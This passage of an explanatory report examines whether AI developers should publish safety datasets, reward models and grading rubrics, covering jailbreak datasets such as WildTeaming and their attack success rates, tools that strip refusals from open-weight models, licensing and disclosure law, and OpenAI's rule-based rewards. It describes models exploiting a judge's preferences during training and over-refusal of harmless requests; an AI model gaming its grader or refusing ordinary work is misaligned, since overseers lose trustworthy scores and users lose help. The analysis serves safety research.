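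*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why publishing vulnerabilities works well for software and may work less well for AI. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Safety training usually lacks at least one of these advantages. Training a model on a published jailbreak may block that version but leave close variants working. The developer of a closed model can update it for everyone at once, while people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the old copy. A language model also has no equivalent of a cryptographic key that its developer could change after a leak.

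Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Few of the jailbreak tactics in WildTeaming would help attackers in this way, because ordinary chatbot users had invented them and were already using them. Collecting them in one place might still help less skilled attackers. The same argument would not justify publishing a new jailbreak that a company's own experts had found and nobody else knew about.

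*WildTeaming at Scale* argues more broadly that the benefit to safety research far outweighs the risk added by the release. The attack results give this some support. Against a 2023 version of GPT-4, WildTeaming obtained a harmful answer for 79.9% of 159 requests, hardly more than the 78.6% for PAIR, an existing automated method. Its advantage was larger when the goal was to find up to five different successful attacks for each request, with an average success rate of 60.1% against PAIR's 44.9%. This improvement should help defenders more than attackers, because a developer needs many different jailbreaks to train on, while an attacker usually needs only one that works.

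Researchers should be careful about justifying publication on the grounds that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking instead what would happen if the whole field adopted the same policy. If every group published because it expected the others to, that expectation would come true even for material they all should have withheld.

### Who has used the public data

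Defenders have clearly used these datasets in several cases. Shi and colleagues note that BeaverTails, another public set of safety preferences, took its prompts from Anthropic's 2022 release. Amazon used HH-RLHF prompts for Rufus-Air, and Ai2 used WildJailbreak in both Tulu 3 and Olmo 3. Older public data gave poor results in the table above, which indicates that the benefit varies with data quality.

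Most evidence on attackers comes from models that people have altered to remove their safeguards. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that lacked proper safeguards. Of these, 637 listed their training datasets. The most common dataset, used by 87 models, was a chat dataset from which its makers had removed refusals and similar content. An attacker can therefore achieve much of what they want by deleting refusals from ordinary data, without any file of rejected answers.

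Lin and colleagues also found 398 datasets with harmful content. According to their descriptions, language models generated 55 of these datasets, 28 came from websites, and another 28 were combinations or parts of existing harmful datasets. That leaves at least 287 others, some of which could well have come from published safety data.

Harmful training data may also be getting less important to attackers. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed between January 2024 and early March 2026, but only 178 harmful datasets. In early 2026, one automated tool accounted for 54% of new models. It suppresses refusal inside the model, so its users don't need to fine-tune on harmful answers. After the tool appeared, the number of new models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

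Public safety datasets have therefore probably helped defenders more than attackers so far. The evidence is uneven because defenders credit their sources in papers, but attackers have no reason to. It is also weak evidence about closed models, which attackers cannot alter in this way, and about subjects such as biological weapons, where one successful misuse could outweigh many small benefits.

### Ways to publish part of the data

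Developers have options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. The table compares four of them by their effect on each risk.

| Measure | Harmful answers | Reversed labels | Map of the defence | Test value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated access | Fewer people can read them | Fewer people can use them | Fewer people can study it | Prompts leak more slowly |
| Prompts without harmful answers | Removed | Attackers must supply the answers | No change | No change |
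| No data on the most dangerous subjects | Worst ones removed | Still possible for other subjects | Hidden for those subjects | Kept for those subjects |
| Delayed release | No change after release | No change after release | Outdated if the developer has retrained | Kept until release |

How well gated access works depends on how carefully someone checks applicants. People who request *GuidedBench*, a set of harmful prompts for testing jailbreaks, fill out a form on how they plan to use it. The form creates a record and may put off casual users, but anyone can invent a research project. One approved user can also repost the file. 10a Labs found that copies of altered models remained available after Hugging Face removed a major distributor's account, and a dataset would be easier to copy than a model.

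If a group releases only its prompts, others have to write their own responses, which is expensive and may introduce inconsistent standards. WildJailbreak avoids this by including a safe response for every prompt, which adds little risk. This format is less suitable for training a reward model or a harm classifier, because both usually need harmful answers for comparison.

Leaving out the most dangerous subjects keeps the worst material private, but it also prevents outsiders from checking a developer's work where mistakes would matter most. Developers who rely on public data would also have fewer examples for teaching their models to refuse requests about these subjects. Delaying publication works best if the developer can fix the weakness before anyone else discovers it. OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 models in 2019 because of concerns about misuse, but two master's students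 at Brown University built and published their own version before the delay ended.

For most subjects, a developer could publish prompts with safe responses and keep its test set private, which would preserve much of the benefit of publishing and avoid the most serious risks. The release could be small, since 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made a large difference, and experts could check a few thousand examples by hand before publication. The case for secrecy is stronger for harmful answers about weapons. A developer that wants outside scrutiny of those answers would do better to let a few vetted researchers examine them on its own systems.

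## Licences, vendor contracts and trade secrets in training data

A developer may have no right to publish a safety dataset, even if it contains nothing private or dangerous. Someone else may own the prompts, responses or labels, or may have supplied them on terms that forbid sharing them.

### Tracing a dataset's sources

When Ai2 assembled the Tulu 3 data, it accepted only datasets with clear licences. Many public datasets combine older ones, and a licence on the combination does not settle the rights to each part. Lambert and colleagues therefore traced the parts by hand and removed those with problems.

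Ai2 rejected ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users had posted online, because the users had not agreed to let anyone train on the conversations or release them as a dataset. Ai2 used WildChat instead. It also removed the ShareGPT portion of UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts for preference training, and left out NVIDIA's preference dataset HelpSteer2, because its prompts drew on ShareGPT. NVIDIA had published HelpSteer2 under a licence that permits commercial use, but it could license only the rights it held, and ShareGPT's users had written those prompts.

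Even a clear licence can restrict how a dataset is used. The licence for No Robots, a set of 9,500 prompts with answers by paid writers, forbids commercial use. Ai2 included the dataset in Tulu 3, but a company using the same recipe for a product would have to leave it out or negotiate with its owner.

NVIDIA wants businesses to use its models, so it filtered its training data for commercial rights. One source was OpenResearcher, a public dataset of more than 97,000 research trajectories. Each trajectory records a model searching a stored collection of web pages, reading some of them and writing an answer. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA removed the examples whose sources lacked clearance for commercial use. That left about 21,700, less than a quarter of the dataset, even though anyone can download all of it.

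NVIDIA reports no similar cut to its 45,000 safety examples. Safety data probably loses less to this kind of filter, because people or models write most of the prompts specially for training. Datasets that reuse real material are the exceptions. Safer-Instruct, for example, started from hate speech and posts about illegal activities, and the people who wrote that material may hold the copyright.

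### Training on another company's outputs

Having a model write the data avoids that problem, but the model provider's terms may restrict how the data can be used. OpenAI's terms of use let customers own what its models write for them, but forbid them to use it to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Anthropic and Google have similar rules. These rules are mainly aimed at rivals that copy a model's abilities on a large scale, but the wording is broad enough to affect open safety data too. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote most of WildJailbreak, and GPT-4o wrote some of Tulu 3's refusals.

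GPT-4o's ratings are outputs as well. If GPT-4o chose the better response in a preference pair, the label came from OpenAI's service, even if open-weight models wrote both responses. This applies to most of Tulu 3's preference data.

It is unclear whether Tulu 3 breaks OpenAI's rule. Ai2 is a non-profit that gives its models away, which is not competition in the usual commercial sense. But a business could have used Ai2's 70B model instead of GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI was selling at the time. Lambert and colleagues report an average score of 76.2 for the 70B model and 69.6 for GPT-4o mini.

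OpenAI's terms are a contract with its customers, so they bind Ai2 but not a university that downloads the data and has never used OpenAI's service. Copyright would bind everyone, but US law requires a human author, so text that a model wrote on its own probably has no copyright. Ai2 warns on its download page that some of the data came from other companies' models and that separate terms apply. A university might well accept that risk, but a company that buys services from OpenAI has agreed to the terms itself and could lose its access.

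Using an open-weight model as the teacher largely avoids restrictions on training with a model's outputs. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to train on its outputs, so the safety responses that R1 wrote for Olmo 3 carry less legal risk than the ones GPT-4o wrote for Tulu 3. NVIDIA used open-weight models for its newer search and terminal data, namely gpt-oss-120b and models from MiniMax, Zhipu and DeepSeek.

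Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also permits developers to train other models on Llama's outputs, as long as the new model's name begins with "Llama". Ai2 had to follow that naming rule anyway because it built on Llama, so its smallest model's full name is Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B. In Ai2's test, Llama 3.1 405B judged responses about as well as GPT-4o, so Ai2 could have used it to produce the preference labels and kept them free of OpenAI's terms with little loss of quality.

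### Who owns bought labels and tasks

Companies such as Surge AI and Scale AI recruit people to write prompts, compare responses and build training tasks for AI developers. Under US copyright law, freelancers generally own what they write until they sign a written transfer. A vendor therefore has to get the rights from its workers before it can transfer those rights to a customer.

Whether a developer may publish data it bought from a vendor depends on the contract. A developer that commissions 10,000 harmful prompts will usually want to own them outright, and could then release them. If it buys a ready-made dataset that the vendor also sells to others, the contract probably permits only training, because publication would leave the vendor with little to sell. These contracts are rarely public, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer isn't allowed to release the data or has decided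 not to.

Developers publish some of the data they pay for. In 2022, Anthropic released the attacks that its crowdworkers had written. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) notes that Surge's experts wrote the prompts and rubrics for AdvancedIF, a test of instruction following that Meta published.

Mehta and Chen work at Surge, and their study is a good example of how much a vendor can disclose about a dataset without releasing it. They used RL to train an NVIDIA model on five of Surge's datasets, one at a time. The tasks covered software engineering, complicated written requests, office work with software tools, charts and business documents. Scores rose by 4.5 to 13.8 percentage points on twelve benchmarks, four of which Surge built.

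The study gives the scoring rules in detail. For written requests, a judge model checks the response against a rubric, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{c + 0.5\,a}{1.5},$$

where $c$ is the share of criteria that the response meets and $a$ is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. A response that meets nine of ten criteria gets 0.6, and one that meets all ten gets 1. The last criterion is therefore worth much more than any of the others, which discourages the model from dropping a requirement.

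Mehta and Chen also describe the task formats, the judge and the training settings, but they give no task counts and do not release the tasks. Another company could copy the reward formula in minutes, but would have to pay experts to write the requests and rubrics. This suits Surge, since the results advertise the datasets it sells. Mehta and Chen compared the training text with the benchmarks, using the same overlap rule as Tulu 3, and found very little shared text, but nobody without the data can repeat that comparison.

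None of the five datasets is safety data, but the one for office work comes close. Its rubrics list things that must not change as well as things the agent must do. If the agent changes something it should have left alone, the reward becomes $0.25c - 0.25$, so even an agent that completes the whole task ($c = 1$) gets zero. After training on this dataset, the model broke a rule in 32.5% of tasks on an outside benchmark, down from 37.3%. Training on the document tasks also helped the model complete more of that benchmark, but it broke a rule in 40.0% of tasks, up from 34.7%. The listed prohibitions may explain the difference, though the two datasets also differ in many other ways. If the prohibitions do explain it, expert-written limits on what an agent may do are valuable enough for vendors to guard closely.

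### What makes training data a trade secret

A developer must respect other people's licences and contracts, but it can choose to give up its own trade secrets. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and could not easily discover it by proper means. California and the EU use similar tests. The law does not stop a competitor from discovering the same information independently, and publication permanently ends the protection.

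Companies can meet the first condition fairly easily. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, cited agreements its employees sign as one of its precautions. The second condition is harder to meet for much safety data. If a competitor could produce an equally good set of refusals from public prompts and an open-weight model, keeping the original secret is worth little. A record of which attacks worked on a company's own model is more likely to qualify, because outsiders would have to find those failures themselves. The proportions of a data mixture can also qualify, even when every dataset in it is public.

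Employees who change jobs take some of this knowledge with them. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it recruited xAI staff and encouraged them to steal confidential information. In June 2026, federal judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for the second time and did not let xAI amend it again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. So a company's general lessons may reach its rivals even if its files stay secret.

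### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data that covers 12 topics. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the topics, which include the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, roughly how many data points they contain, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law covers systems released since 2022 and has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models. It sets no penalties of its own, but the state could probably enforce it under its unfair competition law.

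The law covers post-training because it counts fine-tuning as training, and the summary must describe the datasets "used in the development" of the system, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes it. Fine-tuning that materially changes a system also requires a new disclosure. But developers do not have to list safety data separately. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers. Readers can't tell from it whether the human trainers wrote refusals or material unrelated to safety.

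xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. xAI also claims that the law is too vague, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and takes its property without compensation.

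In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and criticized it for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the decision covers only temporary relief and does not hold that the law is constitutional.

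A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. California's law remains in force. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information would end. Her question is fair because the law does not define how detailed a "high-level" summary must be.

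For safety data, California has the better argument at the level of detail the law now requires. A rival would gain almost nothing from reading that a company pays people to write harmful prompts, because most large developers do. Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law. CAIDP and several AI researchers told the appeals court that undisclosed data can hide problems such as benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They are right, but the summary that AB 2013 requires would rarely expose such problems. Ai2 found the contamination in its safety data by comparing individual prompts, which the law does not require anyone to publish.

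### The EU's summary template

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the requirement in August 2026.

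The template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. It has separate sections for public datasets, private datasets from third parties, web scraping, user data and synthetic data. For private datasets that are not publicly known, a general description is enough. Under the AI Act, regulators must take trade secrets into account, while AB 2013 has no explicit exception for them.

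The section on synthetic data could reveal the most about safety training. Developers are asked to name the commercially available models that generated their data. If a developer had GPT-4o write its refusals, the summary should list GPT-4o, but the developer would not have to disclose that it used the model for refusals.

Publicly available safety datasets will usually be too small for developers to have to name them. The template requires developers to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used of that type, such as text. WildJailbreak has about 262,000 examples, which at 500 tokens each would be 131 million tokens. That is about 0.01% of a trillion, and large models train on many trillions. A developer could train on every public safety dataset and comply with the template without naming any of them.

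## What a published reward model or grading rubric reveals

The disclosure laws in California and the EU cover training data, so a developer can comply with both without explaining how it scored the model's responses during training. Closed laboratories have published little about this scoring. The most detailed account of a safety reward from one of them is OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI had used the method since launching GPT-4 and planned to keep using it, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

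### From written rules to a score

Mu and colleagues wanted to rely less on human labels, partly because labellers fill gaps in their instructions with their own judgment. When ranking responses about self-harm, some labellers preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. Labels also go out of date when a policy changes, and replacing them is slow and expensive.

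The method starts from two written policies. One defines unsafe requests in four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The other assigns each kind of request one of three responses. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used for self-harm, also acknowledges how the user feels. The model should answer everything else, including harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

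The researchers broke these policies down into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user. Rules then rank responses by which propositions are true. If a user asks for malware, a refusal with a short apology ranks highest, a refusal that lectures the user ranks lower, and working code ranks last. If a user asks how to steal a base in baseball, a helpful answer ranks highest and a refusal is unacceptable.

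A grader model checks each proposition. It receives the conversation, the response, a description of the policy and a few examples, and has to answer yes or no. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number $\phi_i$ between 0 and 1. OpenAI used a helpful-only model as the grader because it was more precise at labelling disallowed content. The total reward for a response $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

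$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c).$$

$R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model, which OpenAI trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. Each weight $w_i$ sets how much one feature adds or subtracts. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the kind of response the prompt calls for. Five of them combine several propositions into an overall class, such as "ideal".

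To set the weights, a model wrote four responses of varying quality to each prompt. For a request that called for a refusal, these could be a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with the forbidden content. A fitting program then looked for weights that put the responses in the order required by the rules. For each pair, with $c_a$ ranked above $c_b$, it minimized

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{total}}(p,c_a)\big),$$

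which is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. With so few weights to fit, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

The method needed about 6,700 safety conversations, which OpenAI selected and labelled automatically. The only human labels were for 518 completions, which the researchers used to refine the grader prompts. They compared the resulting model with one trained on human safety labels and one trained only to be helpful. For the results in the table, members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything or by answering everything.

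| Training | Avoided disallowed content (%) | Answered harmless requests (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The model trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests, including the one about baseball. The model trained with the rules was slightly less safe but avoided most of those refusals. Its safety lead over the helpful-only model was small in this test, which had only 70 prompts that called for a refusal. The lead was larger on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, where the helpful-only model avoided disallowed content 69.3% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with the rules and 99.8% for the one trained on human labels.

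### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published the final grader prompts, some example data and the code for fitting the weights. The table lists these alongside the parts another group would have to replace.

| Ingredient | What OpenAI published | What another group could use |
|---|---|---|
| Propositions and rules | All of them | The same ones |
| Grader prompts | All of them | The same ones, after testing |
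| Code and data for the weights | Code and synthetic examples | The code, with new responses |
| Grader | Accuracy figures only | An open-weight model |
| Helpful-only reward model | Nothing | A public reward model |
| Production policy | A simplified example | A policy of its own |

The example policy carries a warning that it "does not reflect any real content policies", so readers still don't know what content OpenAI's products allow. They do learn something about how OpenAI wants its models to refuse. The rules favour a short apology and penalize references to a safety policy. For users who talk about self-harm, the rules prefer responses that do not list specific resources, while NVIDIA's framework for Nemotron 3 Super calls for including them, for example a helpline. Outsiders can compare and criticize the two approaches because both companies wrote them down. OpenAI revealed little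 by publishing its rules, since anyone who has used ChatGPT has seen how it refuses.

The accuracy of the grader prompts depends heavily on the model that runs them. Average accuracy on the hand-labelled responses ranged from 43.78% with the smallest grader to 93.63% with the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4. For the proposition that a response states an inability to comply, the two smallest graders scored 5.6% and 94.4%. These figures add up to about 100%, so each grader probably gave one fixed answer almost every time. The next larger one scored 29.1%. A group that runs the prompts on its own grader would therefore need its own hand-labelled responses to find out which propositions that grader judges accurately. Even OpenAI's largest grader was right only 82.9% of the time about whether a response fully complied with the request.

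### Why the weights do not transfer

The missing reward model causes a different problem. In an invented example, a user asks for malware, and the model produces two responses, a refusal and a working program. The rules add 2 points for a refusal and subtract 2 for disallowed content, and the grader classifies both responses with certainty.

| Reward model | Response | Helpfulness score | Rules | Total |
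|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refusal | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| A | Malware | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| B | Refusal | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| B | Malware | 7 | −2 | 5 |

Both reward models score the malware as more helpful than the refusal, A by 2 points and B by 6, so a benchmark that checks only rankings could give them the same grade. The rules shift the scores by 4 points in the refusal's favor, which leaves the refusal 2 points ahead with A but the malware 2 points ahead with B. Training with B would therefore push the model towards writing the malware.

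A weak grader can cause the same failure with reward model A. If the grader assigns only a 40% probability that the refusal is a refusal, and a 30% probability that the program is disallowed, their totals become 1.8 and 2.4.

Public reward models can score on very different scales. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten of them score the same one-word answers to a question. The standard deviation of the scores was about 3.5 points for one model and less than 0.04 for another. If other reward terms were weighted to suit the first model, they would overwhelm the second model's scores.

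Large weights are a risky default because they can outweigh the helpfulness score. OpenAI set the weights by hand, with values from −1 to 1, then multiplied every value by ten and repeated the experiment. Of the prompts that called for a refusal, the model gave an ideally worded one to 2.9% with the smaller weights, 67.5% with the larger weights and 76.7% with fitted weights. Hand-set weights also generally led to more over-refusal than fitted ones.

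Anyone can refit the weights with OpenAI's code, and Mu and colleagues found that about 300 prompts for each type of response were enough. The recipient still needs a reward model, a capable grader and a model that will write the unsafe responses. They would gain little from the published weights and much more from the procedure for finding new ones. This is a rare case in which a laboratory withheld its most sensitive material and still gave others a method they could rebuild cheaply.

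OpenAI has not disclosed much more since then. Its later methods include rewards for safe partial answers and graders that read the policy text, but it withheld the safety reward when it released the gpt-oss models in 2025. The fuller disclosures over the same period have come from developers of open-weight models.

### Reward models that read and reason

An ordinary reward model outputs a score with no explanation. A generative reward model (GenRM) is a language model that writes out its reasoning about a response before judging it. NVIDIA has released several.

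One kind of reward model is close to OpenAI's propositions. *RLBFF* (2025) describes models that take a conversation and a written principle, and judge whether the response satisfies the principle. The reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the reward is about 2.2. Since the principle is part of the input, a developer can change its principles without retraining the reward model. It can also publish the reward model and keep its principles private, or the reverse. NVIDIA released a trained version, and its model card on Hugging Face reports 81.4% on JudgeBench, a test of how well models judge responses.

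Another kind compares two responses. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA started with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, and used RL to teach it to predict preference labels. The model gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the pair a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Its own reward during this training was

$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |P_{h1}-G_{h1}| - |P_{h2}-G_{h2}| - |P_r-G_r|,$$

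where $P$ is a prediction, $G$ the correct label, $h1$ and $h2$ the two helpfulness scores, $r$ the ranking, and $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the wrong format. If the labels are 4, 2 and a ranking of 2, and the model predicts 3, 2 and 3, it gets −2.

NVIDIA also explains how it made the safety comparisons for this reward model. For harmful prompts, it got the unsafe, rejected responses by using jailbreak templates or by asking models directly and keeping the answers a safety classifier flagged. For harmless prompts, it labeled a normal answer as chosen and a needless refusal as rejected. Five open-weight models wrote the candidates, and NVIDIA picked one pair per prompt at random. The procedure uses no customer data or human labels, so another group could repeat it without OpenAI's or NVIDIA's resources.

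The description also covers how the reward model was used to score responses during training, which can matter as much as the model itself. NVIDIA generated 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgments, so it arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16. Each response comes first in one comparison and second in another, which helps offset any bias toward one position. The reward model was given only the final answers, and the hidden reasoning of the model being trained quickly grew longer. NVIDIA then added a bonus for responses that were shorter than others to the same prompt, and verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy. Someone who downloaded the reward model without these instructions might well end up with the same longer reasoning.

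The version for Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, also accepts principles from the user and permits commercial use, according to a copy of its model card from the hosting company FriendliAI (2026). NVIDIA also used a GenRM outside RL, to build chat data for Ultra's SFT stage. It sampled several answers from another company's model and kept the one the GenRM scored highest. A reward model's scores can therefore affect training at more than one stage.

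The release has already saved another NVIDIA team some work. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues used the preference data from Nemotron 3 Nano, including the safety comparisons, and followed its reward-model recipe. Unlike the original Nemotron-Cascade project, they trained only in the mode where the model reasons before answering, because adding the mode without reasoning made instruction following significantly worse. Their work is good evidence that other teams can reuse the parts, though most outsiders would find it harder than a team at the same company.

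### Rubrics in print

A rubric shows the developer's criteria in plain language. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends giving each criterion a weight, so that factual accuracy counts for more than style. It also recommends "pitfalls", which are criteria for common or dangerous mistakes.

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report for an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, prints some of the rubrics used in training. For tasks with no single right answer, one copy of the model compared pairs of responses written by another. DigitalOcean lists the core criteria as clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity, and says two stricter rules barred responses from opening with praise or justifying themselves. These rules may reflect problems that Moonshot saw in training or feared it would see. The model could learn to praise every question if the judge favoured flattery, or to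 boast if the judge believed a response's claims about its own quality.

Anyone can copy these rules into a prompt, but another model using them would not judge as Moonshot's did, because Moonshot first trained its critic on public and "in-house preference datasets", according to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025). Those in-house preferences shape what counts as clear or objective. The listed criteria also concern style and do not show which requests Kimi K2 should refuse.

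More specific rubrics are more useful to a competitor. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) used thousands of medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Adding the rubric to the prompt raised the models' scores by 31 to 46 percentage points, which is unsurprising because the rubric describes what a good answer contains. They then gave one copy of the model only the question and trained it to match the word-by-word probabilities of a copy that also had the rubric.

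The new method worked about as well as RL with a grader. It raised scores by an average of 6.1 points on the medical tests and 4.9 on the scientific ones, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for RL. It needed no calls to the grader during training, while RL needed about a million for the medical questions. A developer that published its prompts and detailed rubrics but kept its grader secret would therefore give a competitor most of what it needs, at least for questions like these. Rezaei and colleagues did not test refusals.

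### What auditors can learn from a reward model

A trained reward model contains preferences that its developer may never have written down. To find them, Christian and colleagues used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each of the ten public models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. "LOVE" scored highest in a small Gemma-based model, while "freedom" scored highest in a Llama-based model from the same developer.

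The lowest scores were more troubling. The Gemma-based model gave very low scores to "blacks", and the Llama-based one to "homosexuals", alongside slurs and words for violent crimes. Christian and colleagues think this probably comes from the training data. Hateful messages often mention these groups, so the words appear more in rejected responses than in chosen ones, and the reward model learns to score the words themselves low. A chatbot trained with such a model might avoid mentioning gay people even in a friendly answer, though they did not test this.

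The audit also found weaknesses that a model could exploit in training. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, regardless of meaning. Some evasive answers, such as "depends", scored well both when the question was about the greatest thing ever and when it was about the worst. If the same pattern holds for longer responses, a model could raise its reward by avoiding a clear answer. The researchers found similar biases when they searched for longer responses, but such searches cannot cover every possible response.

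The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to words for harm, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues took this as a sign that harmlessness had played a larger part in training the first and helpfulness in training the second. But a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), describes the two models as having the same developer and preference data. If so, different instructions to labellers cannot explain the contrast, and the base models probably do.

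The follow-up tested this by training reward models on Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Offsetting most of it took roughly 100,000 or more preference pairs, and even then a gap remained between Qwen and the other two. Christian and colleagues also mention a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues that observed political bias in reward models but did not establish its source.

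Given these results, two groups could train reward models on the same comparisons but get graders with different values because they started from different base models. Publishing the preference data lets others check what the labellers chose, but they need the trained model to check what it learned from those choices.

Outside inspection could also catch simpler mistakes. OpenAI's first attempt to train on human safety labels produced a model that refused every harmless prompt in the test set. Only a third of the training examples for harmless prompts had included a bad refusal, so refusals were preferred in the reward model's training data about three times as often as they were rejected. The reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. OpenAI discovered this only after running RL, and fixed it by taking refusals from a list of about 50 and adding them to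 the data as bad examples. Anyone with access to the reward model could have found the fault before RL by scoring a few hundred refusals of harmless questions. NVIDIA's method avoids the problem by pairing every harmless prompt with a refusal marked as rejected.

### The risk of optimizing against a public grader

Models learn to produce what a grader rewards even when it is private, because RL trains them to get high scores. The usual argument for secrecy is that models or competitors will learn to do this once the grader is public. Rezaei and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which models trained against one judge increasingly exploited its particular preferences. The models scored highly with that judge, but a panel of other judges did not prefer their responses.

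Training for longer can undo earlier progress. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a model trained with a specially trained generative reward model reached a peak rating of 803 on a separate reference scale, then fell to 501. A model trained with an off-the-shelf grader was at 542 at the same point in training. The study also found that the most accurate grader is not necessarily the best one to train with, so a released reward model's benchmark score is a poor guide to its usefulness to a competitor.

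A public grader, like a public test set, becomes less useful for evaluation once other developers train on it. Mu and colleagues had a mild version of this problem because their automated tests used the same propositions as the training reward, so they added human judges and outside classifiers. A developer can likewise publish the grader it trains with and test its models with a separate, private one.

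Publishing a reward model helps attackers more if the developer also uses it to screen responses in the finished product. An attacker could then use the public copy to search for harmful text that it scores as safe. If the model is used only during training, it never processes users' messages, so knowing its errors does not directly help anyone get past it. Companies should avoid publishing a grader that they use for both training and screening.

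Closed laboratories have a better reason to keep reward models private, one that people debating optimization tend to miss. Developers usually build a reward model by further training a language model, so a laboratory that starts from its own language model would be publishing a modified copy of it if it released the reward model's weights. OpenAI's largest reward models in the 2024 experiments were comparable in size to GPT-4, so releasing one could have given away much of what the company was selling. NVIDIA could easily release the GenRM for Nemotron 3 Nano because the company had built it on Qwen, which anyone could already download.

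A closed laboratory could rebuild its reward model on an open base model, but the rebuilt version might have different values, which would defeat the purpose of an audit. The laboratory would do better to let outsiders submit responses and receive scores. The single-word audit requires only this access, and 128,000 short responses per question is a manageable number. Someone could collect enough scores to train an imitation, so the laboratory would probably want to limit access to approved auditors. Those auditors could still check whether a hotline number raises a score or the word "homosexuals" lowers one, without access to the weights.

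## Publishing the method without the data: deliberative alignment and constitutional classifiers

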